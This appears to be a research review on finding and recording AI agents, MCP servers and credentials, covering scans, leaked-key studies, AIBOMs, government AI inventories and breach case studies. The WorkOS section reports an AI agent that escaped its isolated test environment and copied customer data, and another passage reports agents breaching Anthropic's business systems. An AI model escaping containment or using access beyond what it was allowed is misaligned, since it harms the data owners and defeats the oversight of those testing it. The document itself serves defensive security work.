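Detection is less likely with providers that share addresses, because Agent Detector then has to detect the connection and a shell at the same moment, which happened in only four of the 40 scans. Canale and Soulis did not test a tool that records every name lookup and new process as it happens. Such a tool would avoid much of this problem, but the company would have to collect and store far more data.

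A successful scan provides only the start of an inventory entry: the tool, the laptop, the user, the evidence and sometimes the MCP servers in the settings. It cannot show what the agent's key allows on another system. To protect privacy, Agent Detector records that a key exists but never its value, and it does not read prompts or files.

Even so, an hourly record gradually shows when each employee works with an agent. Canale and Soulis note that French employers with at least fifty staff must consult the works council before introducing technology that can monitor employees' activity. Their tool shows employees a notice about company policy and doesn't block anything, partly because they expect blocking to push people towards personal devices that the company can't see.

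### Whether unlisted tools could multiply

Finding unapproved tools may also become more urgent because agents can make new ones. An agent might write a script, schedule it to run each night and install an MCP server for it, all without IT's approval. If the script calls a model, it might create further tools. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to work out when the number of tools would grow out of control.

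Let $X_t$ be the number of unapproved tools in month $t$, and $A_t$ the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of these employees creates $\rho$ tools a month through the agent. The company retires a share $\delta$ of the existing tools each month, either because it finds and removes them or because people stop using them. A fraction $\phi$ of the tools are themselves agents, and each of those makes $\sigma$ new tools a month. Then

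$$X_{t+1} = (1 - \delta + \sigma\phi)X_t + \rho A_t.$$

The product $\sigma\phi$ is the reproduction rate, the average number of new tools that each existing tool makes per month. If it is lower than $\delta$, the total eventually settles, at $\rho N/(\delta - \sigma\phi)$ for $N$ employees who all use agents. If it is higher than $\delta$, the total grows exponentially, even if the company hires nobody.

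Canale and Soulis illustrate this with 0.5 new tools per agent user a month and a monthly retirement rate that rises from 5% to 15%. At 15%, the total settles at 10 tools per employee, which implies a reproduction rate of 10% a month. A company with 200 employees would then have 2,000 tools. Each month, employees would create 100 tools through their agents, existing tools would create another 200, and the company would retire 300. At 5%, it would retire only 100 of its 2,000 tools, so the total would rise by 200 that month. In the long run, the total would double about every 14 months.

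The numbers are invented to show how the model works. Nobody has measured $\sigma$, and Canale and Soulis don't claim that any company has passed the threshold. They cite evidence that agents increasingly use tools that change things, but this is not evidence that the things agents make go on to make other things. The model also leaves out limits on growth, such as computing budgets or a shortage of useful tasks. A company that paid for every model call would probably notice the rising cost well before the number of its tools had doubled many times.

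The model's assumption that people keep making new tools is easier to believe than its assumption that tools reproduce. Even without reproduction, if 0.5 new tools per employee were made each month and 5% of existing tools were retired, the total would level off at 10 tools per employee. A company that found thousands of unlisted tools therefore could not conclude that they were reproducing, because easy tool-making alone could produce that many.

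Abandoned tools also drop out of the model, but they may still be a security risk, because a script that nobody has run for months can leave behind a static key that still works. Raising the retirement rate makes a company safer only if retirement includes revoking credentials, which requires first finding the tool or the key.

### Whether an agent can answer questions about access

Once a company has found its systems, AI might help complete the record. In *Sola-Visibility-ISPM*, Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether an agent could answer questions about who and what has access to an organisation's systems. They work for Sola Security and tested their own company's agent, without comparing it with any other system.

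The benchmark has 77 questions about a live environment that uses Amazon Web Services (AWS), Okta and Google Workspace. Examples include which active access keys are more than 90 days old and which non-human identities have high privileges. The agent turns each question into database queries, runs them and writes an answer. Five security experts scored each answer 1 if it was fully correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

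| Questions | Number | Average score | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS settings | 39 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Google Workspace settings | 14 | 0.75 | 71% |
| Inventory, across the platforms | 14 | 0.75 | 64% |
| Okta settings | 10 | 0.65 | 50% |
| All | 77 | 0.84 | 77% |

Judging by the scores, 59 answers were fully correct, 11 were partly correct and 7 were wrong. The agent got 9 of the 14 inventory questions fully correct, and these questions matter most for building a list. Newer models would probably do better.

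The agent rarely misunderstood a question. Its errors more often came from writing the database query, especially from adapting an example query badly to the data. Engelberg and colleagues also had two AI models grade the agent's work. The correlation between these models' grades for adaptation and for correctness was about 0.8 in the agent's faster mode, which usually adapts an example and runs it once, and about 0.5 in the slower mode, which checks its progress step by step. The AI graders rated the slower mode higher overall, while the experts rated the faster one slightly higher. These ratings are weak evidence about which mode is better, because the faster mode received a larger share of the AWS questions, which were easiest for the agent.

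Partly correct answers are a particular problem for an inventory because some leave out accounts they should include. A security team that asked for every old key and received 45 of 50 would have no obvious reason to look for the other five. The agent shows the queries it ran, which helps only if someone who understands them reads them.

A company can answer many of these questions without an agent. Engelberg and colleagues wrote the AWS questions from the rules of Scout Suite, an auditing tool that already checks for the same conditions with fixed code. An agent would be more useful for questions that nobody has written a rule for, such as which of the retailer's AI systems can both read customer records and send email. Engelberg and colleagues leave questions like this one, which connect several platforms, for future work.

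## Scans and audits of deployed systems and their documentation

Canale and Soulis had to run their detector on the laptop they wanted to search, but researchers can also study AI systems from outside by contacting tool servers over the internet, searching web pages and apps for keys, and checking the documents that publishers and government agencies release. A scan can find a server that its owner has forgotten and would leave out of a survey response. But it misses systems that outsiders can't reach, and many of a company's AI systems are behind a login or on a private network.

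### Tool servers on the open internet

An MCP server that runs as a web service without a login offers its tools to anyone who finds its address. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is. The team began by searching FOFA and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each the message that normally opens an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

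Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 29.00% required a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a customer management system, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The owner had meant the server to be internal, so an inventory based on the owner's description would have wrongly listed it as internal. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many servers they examined, so readers can't estimate how many of the other open servers hold real data.

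They also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw in its login process. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of them, involved automatic registration, which lets a new agent program register with a server without the operator having to approve it. Many servers ran too few checks on these registrations. In the worst cases, an attacker who tricked a user into approving a login could take over the user's account.

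The 119 servers were not typical of the 2,428 that used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues considered only the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration, so every server they tested had the feature that most often went wrong. They also had to drop 316 servers that they couldn't get into because of strict company access controls, and those may well have been better protected.

### Why 40% and 92% can both be right

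Padilla's scans in July 2026 found that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested had no OAuth. This figure and the earlier study's measure different things, since a server that requires a static key has no OAuth but isn't open to everyone. The two studies therefore don't show that the share of unprotected servers more than doubled in two months.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 search engines | 11 sources |
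| Servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640, over four scans |
| No credential needed to use tools | 40.55% | 23% (106 of 464, in the largest scan) |
| No OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% (380 of the 414 tested) |

Whether a stranger can use the tools matters more, and Padilla's figure for this is lower than that of Zhou and colleagues. Padilla drew partly on registries of commercially run servers, whose owners may be more careful than those of servers found by scanning the internet.

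The remaining difference in the OAuth figures probably comes from how Padilla chose servers to test. A server protected by OAuth normally requires a login on a stranger's first request, and Padilla excluded servers that did this, so most servers with OAuth would never have been tested. The 91.8% is the share without OAuth among servers that let a stranger start a session, not among all MCP servers.

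A scan also can't show how strong a credential is. Padilla reports that the static tokens in the documented cases were often predictable or empty, and a server with an empty token still counts as one that requires a token.

Padilla found 68 flaws serious enough to report to the software's maintainers. In one, a document search tool passed a user's text straight into a database query. In another, a tool for fetching web pages could be pointed at the cloud provider's internal service for issuing credentials. The automated tests flagged far more problems, including 38 servers with possible command injection, in which a server runs an attacker's text as a command. Padilla advises treating these counts as estimates, because only the 68 reported flaws passed a manual check, and one person did all the checking.

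The scans also found 687 tools that appeared to let someone run commands on a server without logging in. Padilla identified these largely from their names and descriptions, and one server can offer many of them, so the number of machines a stranger could control is probably much smaller.

### Why no source finds most of the servers

A search on Censys, another search engine for internet services, returned about 21,000 MCP endpoints in May 2026. Padilla's 640 servers would be about 3% of that total, and the 7,973 that Zhou and colleagues found would be 38%. The true shares are uncertain because nobody confirmed that the Censys results were live MCP servers. Only 28% of Zhou and colleagues' candidates were live MCP servers.

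MCP servers have no central register and no standard port, so any single source finds only some of them. Public records of website certificates reveal servers with "mcp" in their names. Code repositories and package directories reveal servers whose developers published a link. Registries list servers that someone submitted. Search engines like Shodan find machines that respond at an IP address, but they can miss a server that shares its address with other sites on a hosting platform.

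A company can find its own servers more easily than an outsider can, because it can check its cloud accounts and domain names. It would still need an outside scan to find a server like the customer management one, whose owner believed strangers couldn't reach it.

### Half of the servers gone in four days

Padilla's third scan, on 21 July, confirmed 464 servers. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers. If servers disappeared at a constant rate, the time for half of them to go would be

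$$h = \frac{3 \ln 2}{\ln(464/271)} \approx 3.9 \text{ days},$$

where 271 is the number that survived the three days. A list of these servers would be 90% out of date within 13 days. After a quarter of a year, practically every entry would be wrong. To keep nine entries in ten correct, somebody would have to update the list about every 14 hours.

A constant rate is a strong assumption, though, and two scans aren't enough to test it. If 42% of the servers were short-lived experiments and the rest were permanent, the loss over three days would be the same, but a list made at the start of the quarter would still be about 58% right at the end.

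Some of the 193 missing servers may still have been running. The fourth scan found only 25 servers that the third had not. If servers really came and went this quickly, one would expect far more new ones, unless the whole population was collapsing. In the three days before this drop, the number of confirmed servers had jumped from 140 to 464. Changes this large in both directions suggest that the scanner reached more servers on some days than on others. A server that moved to a new web address would also count as missing.

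Even a correct half-life for these servers would not apply to systems inside companies. Padilla attributes the turnover to test runs, temporary previews on hosting platforms and developers' laptops going offline. The furniture retailer's support agent, by contrast, has a 400-day-old static key. A quarterly inventory would probably list such an agent correctly, even if some of its tools had changed.

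More worryingly, Padilla had rated 41 of the 464 servers critical, and only 9 of those (22%) were missing three days later, compared with 43% of the others. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Padilla suspects that the dangerous servers last longer because people use them for real work.

### Keys in public web pages

A stolen key can be enough to get past a login, and some companies publish their keys by accident. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million web pages for exposed keys, using a public archive of page loads from September 2025. The archive contains everything a browser received when it opened each page, including scripts that loaded afterwards.

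Their software looked for text shaped like a key and found about two million candidates for 14 providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Stripe and OpenAI. They then tested each candidate with a harmless request to its provider, and only 1,748 worked. Almost all of the rejected candidates were strings such as tracking codes that happened to look like GitHub tokens. An unverified count of leaked keys can therefore be far too high.

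Companies usually look for leaked keys with static analysis, which scans source code without running it. Demir and colleagues argue that this would miss most of the keys they found. Of the exposures, 84% were in JavaScript files, and 62% of those were in bundles, which a build tool assembles from many scripts just before publication. The build tool can copy a key from a private setting into the public bundle even if the key appears nowhere in the source code. Demir and colleagues base their argument on where the keys turned up and did not scan the same companies' source code, but it is still a good reason for a company to scan its published website as well.

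The working keys appeared on 5,693 domains, roughly one in 1,600 of those in the archive. That is a minimum, because the search covered only home pages and 14 providers. Even a bank that regulators consider critical to the global financial system was affected.

Keys stayed public for 12 months on average. Demir and colleagues emailed the affected organisations and checked the results each day. Within two weeks, exposures on web pages fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of keys that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many organisations had apparently deleted the key from the page without revoking it, which does not stop anyone who has already copied it. Nearly six months after the emails, 660 keys still worked.

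The researchers also had trouble finding anyone to notify. More than half of the 9,746 emails bounced, and they got a message through to only 71% of the sites. A company that publishes a working contact address for security reports could learn about an exposed key before a thief uses it.

Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub tokens and looked up what each one could access. Together, the tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Some tokens gave access to none, while one gave access to 3,496, so an inventory entry that lists only "GitHub token" doesn't show how much that token can reach.

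A token's owner may not know what it allows. One of the tokens belonged to a developer of firmware for a radio transmitter that manufacturers use in drones and toys. The developer first told the researchers that the token could only read public repositories. After checking, the developer acknowledged that it had full access, which would have let a thief alter the firmware. The record for a credential should therefore come from the system that accepts it rather than from its creator's memory.

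### Keys for AI services

Of the 1,748 working keys, 181 were for OpenAI. Other studies have looked for AI keys where developers of AI systems are most likely to leave them.

In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined iPhone apps with features built on language models. They took a random sample of 1,092 apps and kept the 444 whose AI features a tester could use without paying. Testers used each app while software recorded its internet traffic. In 282 of the 444 apps (64%), the traffic revealed a way to use the developer's AI service.

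The paper calls this credential leakage, but that covers three rather different faults:

- In 48% of the 282 apps, the traffic contained a temporary token that a stranger could reuse. Some of these tokens remained valid for up to 100 years, and some servers accepted tokens that had expired.
- In 33%, the developer's own server passed requests to the model without asking for any credential.
- In 19%, the app sent the provider's key in plain text.

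About 12% of all tested apps therefore gave away the provider's key. A stranger could run up the developer's bill through any of the three, but they need different repairs. Revoking a key stops whoever copied it, but when a server requires no credential, there is nothing to revoke. Three months after the researchers notified the developers, only 28% of the apps showed signs of a fix.

A furniture retailer with a shopping assistant in its app could have this problem and find nothing wrong in its list of keys, because the key might be safe on the retailer's server while the server answers requests from anyone.

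Agents can also leak keys that their users give them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add an ability to an agent. It sampled 17,022 skills from a large public marketplace, examined their code and ran them in isolation with fake credentials. It found problems in 520, or about 3%. Logging messages that developers had added for debugging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. In ordinary software, such a message might go to a file that few people open, but agent software often passes whatever a program prints to the model. A key in a debugging message then ends up in the model's context, and from there it could reach the model provider or a transcript log.

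After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a key was written into the code, a much better result than for iPhone apps. However, copies of a skill can still contain a key that was removed from the original. As with the web pages, only revoking the key makes those copies harmless.

GitGuardian (2026), which sells software for finding leaked credentials, reported the largest count. It detected 1,275,105 leaks of credentials for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, up 81% from the year before. By its own figures, leaks of all kinds rose 34% while public code changes rose 43%, so leaks per change fell slightly, although the company announced that leaked secrets are growing faster than software as a whole. Leaks of AI credentials did grow faster than code changes, most likely because many more developers now use AI services.

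GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, and notes that server setup instructions often recommend putting credentials there. Of the valid secrets, 19.2% were Google keys and 14% were database connection strings, which usually contain a login.

These counts don't show how often somebody misused a key. A working key proves that a stranger could have got in, but the owner would have to check logs or bills to find out whether anyone did. The firmware developer reviewed the code's change history and found no sign of tampering. Many owners will never check, and GitGuardian reports that 64% of secrets that were valid in 2022 still had not been revoked in 2026.

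### Valid records with little in them

A buyer who can't scan a supplier's systems may ask for documents instead, such as an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much these records contain. They used a free generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to produce AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator reads each model's public page and arranges what it finds in a standard format.

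Every record contained all the fields that the format requires. The rest of the contents varied widely.

| Field | Share of the 97,940 AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
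| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The two lines about descriptions show that a valid record can be useless. The format only requires that a description exist, so placeholder text passes. Only 211 records had an informative description.

The generator also scores each record out of 100, and the scores overstate how much the records disclose. The lowest score in the study was 46.6. A record can get this by earning 20 points for the required structure, 8 for basic metadata, 14.3 for identifying the model, 5 for links and 1.8 of the 30 available for model documentation. These add up to 49.1, and the generator deducts 5% for missing fields. A supplier could therefore score nearly half marks while disclosing almost nothing about how the model was trained or where it fails. If the retailer's purchasing rules asked only for an AIBOM in the standard format, that supplier would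 comply.

Some of the gaps probably arose because the generator missed information that publishers had provided. Eleven fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in every record, and it is hard to believe that the publishers of almost 98,000 models had written nothing about intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear.

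But publishers clearly differ too, since the same generator found much more information for some models than for others. Technical limitations appeared in 49% of the records for models whose pages listed both a research paper and the model's datasets, compared with only 7% for models whose pages listed neither. A retailer choosing between two free models could reasonably take a paper and a list of datasets as a sign that the publisher had documented other things.

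The study covers models that anyone can download, so it can't show what a company would learn about a model it rents from a provider. Such a model may have no public page. Information in a completed field may also be false, and the Johns Hopkins team often could not verify what publishers had written.

### Official lists of AI uses

US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has checked several of them. The inventories describe what the AI is used for, such as choosing which tax returns to audit, and are not meant as security records. They are still valuable evidence, because few other organisations have had an outside auditor examine their AI lists and publish the results.

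GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 agencies, 20 of which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five agencies gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate entries, and some did not say whether a use was planned or running. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

An auditor who compares the entries in an AI inventory with its instructions can find blank fields but not missing systems. For its audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), GAO also interviewed officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS inventory grew from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, and that more than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. Officials also mentioned several AI tools that were not in the inventory, which the IRS had hired contractors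 to provide to help build criminal cases.

GAO recommended that the IRS make clear to staff that contracted AI and sensitive law enforcement AI belong in the inventory, and that it identify all existing contracts that involve AI. This suggests the tools were left out because staff didn't understand that bought tools counted and nobody had gone through the contracts. The retailer could make the same mistake with an agent that its marketing department rents from an agency. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which GAO listed as open.

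MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the Small Business Administration failed to publish the required AI inventories from 2021 to 2024. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. Anyone who took the missing inventories to mean that the agency had no AI in those years could not have checked that assumption.

The newest follow-up concerns the Department of Homeland Security. In 2024, GAO found that gaps remained in the department's 2023 inventory. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that in February 2026, more than two years after the original audit, GAO found that the latest inventory contained the required information. But the article also reports that the entries include little about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, so a member of the public could read a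 complete entry and still be unable to judge the risk of a mistaken match or a wrongful arrest.

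## What incident reports show about missing records

A company can have poor records for years without losing anything, so counting blank fields and exposed keys doesn't show how much they matter. Incident reports are more direct evidence because they describe what a company lost and sometimes what it knew beforehand. Useful questions about each incident are whether the company had listed the system, whether it knew what the credentials allowed, who could reach the system and where the data went, and how long it took to say who was affected.

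### An AI tool that one employee connected

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had read some of its customers' settings. Vercel (2026) reports that the incident began at Context.ai, a small AI company. In June 2025, Context.ai had released an office suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Somebody later stole OAuth tokens that Context.ai held for its users, and one of them gave access to the employee's Google account and from there to Vercel's internal systems.

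Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so it had presumably signed no contract with the company and sent it no questionnaire, and the lists kept by legal and procurement would not have included it. An administrator could have found the grant in Google's admin console, but Vercel's bulletin doesn't reveal whether anyone had looked. A list of grants would have prevented the loss only if somebody had used it to revoke this one before the theft. Requiring an administrator to approve broad grants would have worked without a list. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant the permissions without an administrator's approval.

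Context.ai also seems to have lacked a list of the tokens in the environment affected by an intrusion. It stopped the intrusion in March, hired a forensic firm and warned one customer. It learned only on 19 April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens too. With a list, it could have revoked all the tokens in March. It is unclear whether that would have been early enough, because neither company has published when the intruder first used the Vercel employee's token.

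Vercel's customers also needed good records. The intruder had read environment variables, the values a program reads when it runs, which often include keys. Vercel warned that keys still work after a project is deleted, so customers had to know which system each key opened and revoke it there.

### A token that its owner knew about

In August 2025, a thief stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft, whose AI chat agent, Drift, handled enquiries on other companies' websites. Many of those companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer details, and the tokens gave access to their Salesforce accounts. The thief targeted more than 700 Drift customers, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

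One of them, the security company Zscaler, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. It knew that the token still worked and planned to retire it by the end of August. Sam Curry, its chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that Zscaler had deliberately waited to make sure nothing still used the token. The thief copied customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases before Zscaler retired it.

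Zscaler lost data through a token that still worked, not through a gap in its inventory. The furniture retailer could lose data the same way if it recorded an unused key perfectly but left it working. A log of the token's last use might have let Zscaler revoke it sooner. It might also have been better to revoke the token in July and restore it if something broke. The supplier, Salesloft, had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and, by Curry's guess, hundreds or thousands of others.

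SpyCloud's *Security incident involving a third-party application* describes SpyCloud, too, as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift. The statement doesn't reveal whether SpyCloud knew it still had a working connection.

Okta still used Drift when somebody tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempts failed because they came from internet addresses that Okta had not approved. To restrict addresses this way, a company needs a record of where each supplier's software connects from. CyberScoop describes gathering this information as laborious manual work that needs every vendor's help. In *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Okta writes that it has required a short list of controls for critical suppliers since late 2023, and that these controls protected it again when intruders compromised another supplier, Gainsight, in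 autumn 2025.

This is a convenient story for a security vendor to tell, but Zscaler drew the same lesson about restricting addresses from its own loss.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, used the Drift chatbot to let visitors to its own site contact it. Cloudflare (2025) found that the thief had copied the text of its support cases. The company doesn't ask customers to put credentials in support cases, but when it searched the stolen text, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. An inventory entry that described this data as contact details and support correspondence would have been accurate but would have left out the tokens, the most dangerous part. A chatbot for website visitors probably doesn't need to read every support case, so comparing the permissions Drift was granted with those it used might have warned Cloudflare that Drift had more access than it needed.

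Customers also needed to know what else they had connected to Drift. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google first relayed Salesloft's view that the theft did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, they advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised, because the thief had also read email in a few Google accounts. A company with a complete list of Drift's connections could have revoked them all after the first notice.

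### An internal tool open to the internet

WorkOS sells login software to other software companies. In October 2026, an intruder copied customer data from a tool that the company's sales staff used to look up accounts. WorkOS does not describe the tool as an AI system, but like the retailer's support agent, the tool combined data from sales records, support systems and customer conversations. The intruder was an AI agent that, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), had escaped its isolated environment while a security researcher was testing it on cybersecurity benchmarks.

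WorkOS lists four gaps:

- Anyone on the internet could reach the tool's programming interface, although only staff should have been able to.
- The tool accepted a predictable credential intended for developers' own machines.
- It did not limit how quickly a caller could request records.
- Monitoring missed the first access on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on 30 October, after the bulk copying had ended.

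WorkOS apparently knew that the tool existed. It had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger controls, but had not yet moved this one. An inventory would probably have kept listing the tool as "internal" until somebody checked from outside, as with the customer management server that Zhou and colleagues found. A list of the credentials that the live tool accepted would have included the development credential, but a list based on the tool's design might not have. The last two gaps were missing controls, and recording them would have helped only if somebody then added the controls.

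WorkOS's own records could not show what happened to the data afterwards. The researcher contacted WorkOS only after the company had published its first bulletin, and an outside forensic firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. But WorkOS has only the researcher's word that they deleted the data and shared it with nobody.

### How long it took to say who was affected

| Incident | Earliest known access | When the company learned | When customers began to hear |
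|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, at Cloudflare | 12 August 2025 | 23 August | 2 September |
| Vercel | Not published | By 19 April 2026 | Date not published; more affected accounts found later |
| OpenCode Console | Night of 16 October 2026, possibly earlier | By the next morning | 17 October |
| WorkOS | 25 October 2026 | 30 October | 2 November |

OpenCode makes a coding agent, and its optional Console service stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached a legacy system at the company on the night of 16 October. OpenCode emailed the affected users, 1.4% of the total, the next morning.

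Cloudflare needed ten days after hearing about its breach, and the difference from OpenCode probably has a lot to do with the kind of data each company had to check. OpenCode could look up which accounts had linked a provider, while Cloudflare had to write software to search free text for anything that looked like a key. A company that keeps credentials out of its support tickets, or regularly searches the tickets for them, would have less to do after a theft.

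Cloudflare also relied on its supplier to tell it about the incident. Salesloft cut Drift's connections and posted a notice on 20 August, three days before anyone told Cloudflare. If Cloudflare's inventory entry for Drift had named someone to follow the supplier's notices, Cloudflare might have started responding on the 20th.

WorkOS lost five days because it did not detect the first access. It began notifying customers three days later, while still working out the impact on each organisation, according to its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026).

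A quick warning can still leave customers with a lot to find out. OpenCode has not disclosed when the access began, which system the intruder reached or how many keys that system held. It says the keys "may have been exposed", though some users have reported charges they did not recognise, including $1,700 in one case. A spending limit in Console does not cover use of a stolen key elsewhere. Customers who had one key for everything had to find and update every program that used it, while those with a separate key for Console could revoke it without interrupting anything else.

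News reports on another incident from the same month answer few of these questions. Agents run by the security startup Cathedral found ways into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), and Anthropic confirmed limited access. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software. According to a secondhand summary, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), Anthropic said it detected some of the activity itself and closed the access the same day. If so, Anthropic responded quickly, but it is unclear whether the company had a good record of what the third-party software could reach.

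### Which records would have mattered

Nobody can rerun these incidents with better records, so the table below gives judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Incident | Could have prevented harm | Would only have sped up the response | Would have changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | A list of OAuth grants, if somebody had revoked the broad one | Each customer's list of the keys it stored with Vercel | An AIBOM for Context.ai's office suite |
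| Drift, at Zscaler | Possibly a log of the token's last use | A list of the data Drift could read | A fuller description of Drift |
| Drift, at Cloudflare | The permissions granted and used, if Cloudflare had then narrowed them | A list of everything connected to Drift, and a note that support text contained keys | Salesloft's answers to a questionnaire |
| WorkOS | An outside check of who could reach the tool, or a list of the credentials it accepted | Logs that someone reviewed daily | The tool's name on a list |
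| OpenCode Console | Unknown, because OpenCode has not described the legacy system | Each customer's list of programs that use the key | A list of the models each team used |

The records that could have prevented harm needed somebody to act on them, which is why knowing about its token did not protect Zscaler. Records are more dependable for speeding up a response, because people have a strong reason to read them after a breach.

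Most of the useful records concern credentials and exposure, and none concerns the model. This is partly because the intruders used stolen or weak credentials in every incident except the one at OpenCode, where their route is unexplained. If an agent had followed instructions in a stranger's email and sent out data, the list of tools and untrusted inputs would have mattered much more. So the table is a poor guide to which records matter across all AI incidents.

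### What studies of breached organisations add

IBM's annual study covers many more breaches, but in much less detail. The 2025 edition covered 600 breached organisations. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reported that roughly one in five of a new sample of 602 had such a breach, and that 92% of those lacked proper controls.

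The share of AI breach victims that lacked access controls is little evidence that the missing controls caused the breaches, unless we also know the share among other companies. Suppose that 920 of 1,000 companies lack a control that does nothing, and that one company in ten suffers a breach whether or not it has the control. About 92 of the 100 victims would lack the control, the same share as among the other companies.

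IBM's data allow a rough comparison. In the whole 2026 sample, 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the study, puts the share with an AI incident at 21%. If the questions about controls measured the same thing, these percentages imply the following numbers.

| AI access controls | Organisations | Had an AI breach | Share |
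|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 241 | About 10 | 4% |
| No | 361 | About 116 | 32% |

The difference is large, but access controls may not explain all of it. Respondents described their controls after the breach, and those whose AI system had just failed were more likely to decide that its controls had not been "proper". Organisations with access controls probably also had more security staff and gave their systems narrower permissions.

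Another problem is that every organisation in the sample had suffered some breach, so those without an AI breach must have suffered an ordinary one. If large companies are more likely both to have AI access controls and to attract ordinary attacks, they would enlarge the group with controls and no AI breach, even if the controls did nothing.

Access controls very likely prevent some breaches. Okta's logs, for example, recorded a stolen token failing because of an address restriction. One well-documented refusal like this is stronger evidence about cause than the 92% figure because people can see how the control worked, although it can't show how often the control would help.

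IBM also found that a lack of visibility into the number and location of applications was associated with breach costs $201,165, or about 4%, above the global average of $4.99 million. Emerging Europe points out that the study considers each factor in isolation and does not establish causes. A company with thousands of applications will find them harder to list, and its breaches will probably be more expensive anyway. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was less careful about causes, stating that shadow AI and a lack of governance "are driving up breach costs".

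Cloud misconfigurations and compromised connected applications, interfaces or plug-ins were the most commonly reported AI incidents, at 27% each. Vercel and the Drift customers had incidents of the second type. Only 29% of the organisations regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, a check that might have found the access the Vercel employee had granted.

These results describe only the organisations that took part. The researchers chose the sample by judgement, did not test whether companies that declined differed from those that took part, and thought the sample probably favoured organisations with mature security programmes. They also drew a new sample each year, so the fall from 97% to 92% doesn't show that any company improved. Those percentages mean that about 2 of 78 organisations had proper controls in one year and about 10 of 126 in the next.

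*Sophos 2026 Report Details Escalating Security Threats* (Apostol, 2026) describes a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders by the security vendor Sophos, in which 71% reported an identity-related breach in the past year. Victims named weak management of machine identities as a root cause in more than 40% of breaches, but this figure has the same weakness as IBM's 92% because it comes only from organisations that were breached. Comparing how the 71% and the other 29% managed their machine identities would be more informative, although the 29% would still include some organisations that had failed to notice a breach.

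### Incidents that nobody publishes

Public accounts of incidents come from a small and unusual group of companies. When CyberScoop interviewed Okta and Zscaler, nearly 40 of the more than 700 Drift targets had disclosed that the campaign affected them, and more than half of those were security vendors. Security vendors tend to have better logs than a retailer, and their customers expect an explanation. In the published timelines, companies usually discovered the problem within days or weeks. This is probably faster than normal, since the breached organisations IBM studied took 247 days on average to identify and contain a breach.

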